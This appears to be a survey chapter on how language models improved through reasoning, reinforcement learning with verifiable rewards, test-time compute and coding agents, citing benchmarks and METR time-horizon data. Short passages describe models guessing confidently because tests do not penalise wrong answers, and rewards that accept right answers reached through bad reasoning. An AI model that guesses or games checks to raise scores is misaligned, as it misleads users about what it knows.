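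Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always scores better than declining, even when p is only 1/365. Developers who use these scores to choose between models end up with models that guess, like students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

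Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so declining is better.

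OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, the factual test. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52 percent and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors.

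Some newer tests do penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a factual test by a firm that compares models. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts and a refusal does neither, so guessing pays only when the model has a better than even chance. The firm also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

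The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It doesn't say how often the model is wrong overall. These are results from fall 2026, as percentages of all questions except for the rate:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |
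| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 67 |

The Gemini and Opus results are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The approximate figures and the shares of wrong answers follow from the firm's definitions.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent, higher than any of these four models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right. Fable has the best net score, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't know the answer to, because there are fewer of them. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 percent, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot.

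Someone reading an answer has more use for a model's error rate on the questions it does answer. Excluding partial answers, that rate is about 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 7 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 13 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Argon is the most reliable when it answers, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

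Models have improved on this test within a year. When the firm launched it in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, and the current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. But progress has not been steady. On the current version, the rate for OpenAI's strongest model rose from 50 to 59 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's rose from 4 to 11 percent between Argon and Carbon, while accuracy rose by 10 points.

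## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

Since 2022, developers have found two more ways to improve a model's answers with more computation. The model can write out its working before it answers, and developers can train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Longer working takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, while the extra training happens only once. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, combine both methods.

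### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google added a few sentences of working between the question and the answer in each example of a few-shot prompt. With eight such examples, the largest PaLM model solved 57 percent of the school math problems in GSM8K, up from 18 percent when the examples gave only the answers. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought.

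The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that a large InstructGPT model needed no examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised its GSM8K score from 10 to 41 percent.

Writing out steps helps because a transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard that token is to predict. A model that answers immediately must fit the whole calculation into one pass through its layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. A model that writes 100 tokens of working first gets 100 times the computation, and attention lets it use each written result in every later step. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, and each step is easy. When GPT-3 answered directly, it got most two-digit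 multiplications wrong.

More computation alone is not enough, though. When Wei's team had models write a row of dots the same length as the equation needed to solve the problem before answering, the models did no better than when they answered at once. Writing the explanation after the answer didn't help either.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A prompt can only draw out behavior that the model has already learned. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, but did not publish the method. It previewed the model on September 12, 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

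DeepSeek published one in January 2025, together with a model called R1. Its simplest version, R1-Zero, started from the base model DeepSeek-V3 and used no worked examples. Training repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes a group of solutions, often 16. The random choice of tokens makes them differ.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
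4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average solutions become more likely and those in worse-than-average solutions less likely.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program that checks arithmetic is much harder to exploit than the reward model in RLHF, but it checks only the result, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the full reward.

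DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, for the last step. For each solution i in a group, it computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the solution's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a group of 16, the advantages are:

| Correct solutions | Average reward | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
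|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

When only a few attempts at a problem succeed, training strongly reinforces them. When every attempt fails, the advantage is zero for all of them, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a developer would most like the model to learn from.

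The training then maximizes the average, over all tokens of all solutions, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the solution. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a token from a successful solution up to 20 percent more likely raises the objective, but going further doesn't raise it any more. This limit keeps each adjustment small, because a few attempts are weak evidence. The original method also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as RLHF does, but many later recipes leave it out.

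R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 16 to 71 percent during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own work, which DeepSeek had not asked for. It also mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable worked examples and alternated reinforcement learning with more ordinary training. DeepSeek compared both with its earlier chat model and with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1:

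| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

### Spending more compute on each answer

Before o1, researchers had already measured what a finished model gains from extra computation at the time of use, which they call test-time compute. The simplest way to spend it is to try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

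1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Averaging this chance over all the problems in a test gives the pass@k score, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested a model with 2 billion parameters on a set of contest programming problems. It solved 0.02 percent of them with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

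Generating many attempts helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Tests can do that for code, but without a checker, the usual methods, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 percent on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83 percent with the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a separate scoring program picked from 1,000.

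In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested whether using more compute to answer a question could replace a bigger model. They chose the best way to use that compute for each problem, and a small Google model beat one about 14 times larger on mathematics problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, extra attempts barely helped, and more pre-training was a better use of compute.

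*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers an explanation based on problem difficulty. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts and hard ones remain, so the failure rate after k attempts falls as a power law, k^(−β). If β is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the failures. In Levi's model, β rises with training until it reaches a limit set by the problems, so a developer should train first and increase the number of attempts afterwards. The model is a much simplified linear regression, which he checked on simulations and two small real datasets.

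Reasoning models mostly spend the compute on one long chain of thought instead of many short attempts. OpenAI published two charts with o1, one for scaling reinforcement learning and one for scaling compute per answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) read from them that 100 times as much compute per answer raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. He found a similar climb in several other models and tests, though some level off earlier. He argues that most of the gain from turning a base model into a reasoning model came from its ability to use chains about 30 times longer, and that reinforcement learning gave a smaller boost at any fixed length.

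Longer reasoning costs users more money and makes them wait longer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes two ways to address this. During training, Meta subtracts a penalty for thinking time from the reward. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again and improved further. Meta can also run several copies of the model in parallel, which uses more compute without making the user wait much longer.

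### Spending more compute on reinforcement learning

Pre-training has had scaling laws since 2020, but reinforcement learning had nothing comparable until October 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They measured the share of new problems it solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

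R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B the steepness. With B at 2, the model has made 90 percent of that gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times. The score then levels off, whereas a loss has kept falling slowly over the whole range anyone has measured.

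The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the final score landed close to the forecast. A developer can therefore test a recipe with a short run before starting the full one. Short tests still need care, because some methods that led early had lower ceilings. Storing the numbers in the model's final layer in 32 bits instead of 16 raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because rounding had made the outputs of the copy that writes solutions differ slightly from those of the copy being trained. Allowing longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

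Meta reported in 2026 that Muse Spark's scores on problems in the training set rose by a steady amount each time Meta multiplied the training steps by the same factor, and that accuracy also grew smoothly on problems outside it. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks the same, so these results don't show where the ceiling is. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the same runs, then trained for nearly twice as long. The scores of a model trained only on mathematics kept following the line, while those of a model trained on mathematics and code bent toward a ceiling. Forecasts held up well for mathematics and poorly for coding and planning.

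Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They used chess because trying every split on ordinary language models would cost too much. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to imitate some written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Lower loss after pre-training predicted better performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. Longer pre-training likewise led to better performance and faster improvement in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5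 to 32 percent as the total budget grew.

### How large the share has become

The few figures on real models show that the compute used for reinforcement learning rose quickly from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of what pre-training took. OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1. A chart in xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which do not publish the figure, had not quite reached that point.

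He bases his case that reinforcement learning scales poorly on this rising share. In OpenAI's chart, 100 times the training compute raised o1's AIME score only from about 33 to 66 percent, half the slope of the curve for compute per answer. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much compute per answer. OpenAI's later chart, which extends to o3, shows a roughly similar trend, with scores rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

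Such increases were affordable only because they began so small. The next table takes pre-training compute as 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Share of total | Effect of ten times more reinforcement learning on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over by late 2025 and that further progress would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer. The million-fold estimate depends on a series of rough conversions between kinds of scaling, so it is less certain than his 10,000-fold estimate.

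One reply is that the slope depends on the method and the model. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Shen and colleagues likewise found that each tenfold increase in that compute brings a larger gain when the pre-trained model is better. Scaling pre-training and reinforcement learning together should therefore work better than scaling reinforcement learning alone. Training that shortens solutions, as Meta's did, also saves money on every use because each answer needs fewer tokens.

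These replies change the size of the gains but not the shape of the curve. As Ord says, each further gain on the straight-line fits still takes ten times as much compute as the last. Progress did not slow in the following year, and the evaluator METR found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That doesn't settle the matter, because better pre-training, better methods and longer reasoning all contributed, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

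### New abilities or old ones?

Reinforcement learning may teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it may only make the model use its best existing ways more often. A developer who believes the second view would put more money into pre-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for that view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

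Lucky guesses could explain this result on mathematics, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 such GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems. Training a small model on R1's written solutions, a method called distillation, did widen the range of problems it could solve.

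Other work supports this reading. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that base models could already carry out individual acts of complex reasoning before reinforcement learning. According to research reviewed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly changes a few tokens where the model has to choose a direction, and inserting the trained model's choices at those points recovers most of the gain.

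The evidence on the other side comes from tasks that base models rarely solve. Cheng and colleagues found that after training on mathematics, a model's single-attempt score on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. On many mathematics tests they saw the same pattern as Yue's team, so the result depends on the task. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made correct moves that had been almost absent more likely, along with some wrong ones.

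Cheng and colleagues also had a model sort solutions by approach. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, an average of 2.66 against the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7 percent of its solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. However, an approach the base model takes 2 percent of the time would be absent from all 16 attempts 72 percent of the time.

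A further test is whether a model can combine skills it has learned separately, and here the experiments conflict:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *OMEGA* (2025) | Mathematics problems that need two trained skills at once | Large gains on each skill, little on the combination, and almost none where a new strategy was needed |
| Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* | Countdown, reaching a target number by arithmetic | Models solved problems with more numbers, and with solution structures unseen in training |
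| *Select and Improve* (2026) | Chains of three to five small algebra problems | Large gains if the model had first seen worked two-part chains, none without them |

The last result suggests that the model needs some successes to build on, which could reconcile the other results. The GRPO formula implies the same. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action after training has included enough groups in which that action won, and that researchers can calculate in advance how many groups it needs.

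Much of the dispute is therefore about how rare an ability can be before we call it absent. Suppose a base model finds a certain solution once in 10,000 attempts. A pass@1,024 test would miss it nine times out of ten, and users would almost never benefit from it. Training would produce it about once in every 625 groups of 16 attempts, and each success would make the approach more likely on similar problems. By the end, the model might use it routinely. Whether training created the ability or brought it out makes no difference to the user, but because training depends on these occasional successes, a developer can expect it to fail on problems where they are rarer still.

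Cai and colleagues tried to get past that limit. They identified problems that a model could not solve, or could barely solve, in 256 attempts. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave the model a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new approaches may have come from the stronger model, so this result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, but it shows that very few examples can be enough to get the training started.

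### Faster progress since 2024

The change is visible in overall scores. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
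| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

OpenAI's models gained 2.5 points in the 14 months before GPT-4o and 14 points in the seven months after. The older scores are uncertain (GPT-4's could be anywhere from 115 to 133), so the size of the jump is uncertain too. The estimated turning point also comes five months before o1-preview, and Epoch AI says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

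Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three measures (the index, time horizons and a collection of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The researchers caution that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and larger budgets per answer all arrived within the same few months, so they can't tell from the data which mattered most.

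The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too little to detect a change reliably. The measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

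## How did language models become coding assistants?

Computer code is text, so a model trained to predict text can learn to write it. Code is also easier to check than most other writing, because a computer can run it to test whether it works. Early tests showed that GPT-3 could write simple Python functions, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code.

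### Codex and HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected Python files from 54 million repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They filtered the files down to 159 gigabytes and trained models with up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. As with ordinary text, the loss followed a power law in model size, and each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 9 percent. Starting from a trained GPT model made training faster but gave no better result than starting from scratch. The team suspected this was because the collection of code was so large.

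To test the models, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Software runs each function on an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published ones. They ran the programs instead of comparing them with a reference solution because two correct programs can look very different. Wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

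| Model | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 12 billion parameters | One attempt | 0% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | One attempt | 28.8% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 100 attempts, at least one correct | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | One attempt | 37.7% |
| Codex-S | 100 attempts, keeping the one with the highest average token probability | 44.5% |
| Codex-S | 100 attempts, at least one correct | 77.5% |

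Codex-S is a version trained further on correct, self-contained functions. The rows for 100 attempts with at least one correct are pass@100 scores, the measure that researchers later used for reasoning models. The obvious way to estimate such a score is to put the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this comes out too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k programs contains at least one of them:

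pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of the 200 programs are correct, a random sample of 100 will miss both with probability (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 25 percent, so pass@100 is about 75 percent for that problem. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100, gives 63 percent.

Codex's success rate varied widely between problems. It was 90 percent for adding 1 to every number in a list, 17 percent for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 percent for reversing a function that scrambles text in groups of three letters.

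Scores on HumanEval rose quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, solved 47 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 92 percent with 100 attempts. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Code Llama solved 69.5 percent with one attempt. By 2024, the best assistants solved more than 90 percent.

### From finishing lines to doing whole tasks

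A separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview in June 2021. Copilot worked inside the code editor and used the text around the cursor to suggest the next line or the rest of the function. The programmer could accept, change or ignore the suggestion.

Copilot could not use the method behind the 77.5 percent score, because someone halfway through a function usually has no tests for it yet and doesn't want to look through 100 suggestions. The software has to choose one, and the best method Chen and colleagues found for choosing raised Codex-S's score only from 37.7 to 44.5 percent. This left most of the checking to the programmer.

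To do a whole task, a model has to find the relevant files, change them and check whether the change worked. It needs a way to act on the computer and a longer context window than GPT-3's, which would hold only a small file. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the prompt, runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the context and calls the model again.

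Suppose someone reports that exporting a table leaves out the last row. An agent might handle the report like this:

1. The harness gives the model the report and a list of the commands it can use. The model writes a command to search the project for "export", and the harness runs it and returns the matches.
2. The model opens the most likely file and finds a loop that stops one row early.
3. It writes a test that exports three rows and expects three back. The test fails, which confirms the bug.
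4. It corrects the loop and runs all the project's tests. The new one passes, but an older one now fails, with an error message saying that a report has four rows instead of three.
5. The message names a second file. There the model finds that an earlier programmer had worked around the bug by adding an empty row to every report, and it deletes the workaround.
6. All the tests pass. The model writes a summary of its changes and asks for no more commands, so the harness stops.

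The error message in step 4 gave the model information that was in neither the bug report nor the first file. A model that had to write its whole answer at once would have fixed the loop but broken the reports.

Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake finishes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, the figure is 82 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found this kind of improvement in records of failed runs. Twelve of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though it was also failing on harder tasks. Reinforcement learning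 suits long coding tasks well because a project's tests can supply the reward.

### SWE-bench

In October 2023, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released *SWE-bench*, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request from GitHub, along with the project's code at the time, and has to produce changes to the code. Software applies the changes and runs the tests that came with the human programmers' fix. The changes must make the tests that failed on the old code pass, without breaking any that already passed.

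Claude 2, the best model in the first SWE-bench tests, solved 1.96 percent of the problems. It had to answer in one go, using files that a search program had picked out. In spring 2024, the group that built the benchmark gave GPT-4 a harness called SWE-agent, which let it open files, edit them and run commands. It solved about 12.5 percent.

Some SWE-bench problems were unfair because the issue report left out necessary details or the tests accepted only one particular solution. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 percent of them in November 2025.

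By then the test no longer distinguished strong models well, and it covered only a small part of programming. The programmers who checked the 500 problems had judged that all but 45 would take an engineer less than an hour. The original fixes are also public, so models may have seen them in training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score. It had audited problems that models often failed and found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce details of some of the original fixes from memory. Developers moved to harder collections such as Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, which needs larger changes across several files. The best models solved only about 23 percent of its public problems when it came out in September 2025.

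### Measuring tasks by length

Each new test has its own scale, so scores on HumanEval and SWE-bench can't be compared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, proposed a scale that doesn't depend on a single test and measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

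| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

They hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded over 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without human attempts, researchers estimated the length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

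P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, σ is the S-shaped function from the reward model in RLHF, and the fit determines h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off with length. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β at 0.86 (a made-up value), the curve gives:

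| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

This model's horizon at 80 percent reliability is a fifth of its horizon at 50 percent, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50 percent ones.

The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was 2 seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the later models' figures in January with 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long:

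| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

On these tasks the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The tasks soon became too easy. In May 2026, when METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then built a harder set, with some tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new set, and that horizons were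 doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would mean a doubling about every four months. This agrees fairly well with METR's rate, but it is only a rough check because the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

A horizon of 27 hours measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

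The rate of growth is better established than the time horizon of any one model. METR has published horizons of 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3, depending on the tasks and the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier ones. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set had human timings, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for such uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

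Doubling the time horizon also isn't equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the progress in 2023 and 2024 may have come from models crossing the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

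The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work, since they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models did worse on tasks that lacked clear feedback or required them to find out what information they needed, although they improved at a similar rate on these messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the best model available on September 1 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability on METR's scale. This is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

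Naam estimated the horizon by converting from the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale. The estimate is probably too high, because METR itself measured 27 hours in November at only 50 percent reliability. With the usual ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, the 80 percent horizon would be between four and a half and seven hours, still more than 20 times as long as 12 minutes.

METR's November update included some work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimization tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

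### Do programmers work faster?

A model can do well on tests without saving anyone time, so researchers have also run controlled trials. In the best-known early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues, who included GitHub staff, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use Copilot. They took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took.

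METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took about 20 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, so people's own impressions of the benefit are weak evidence.

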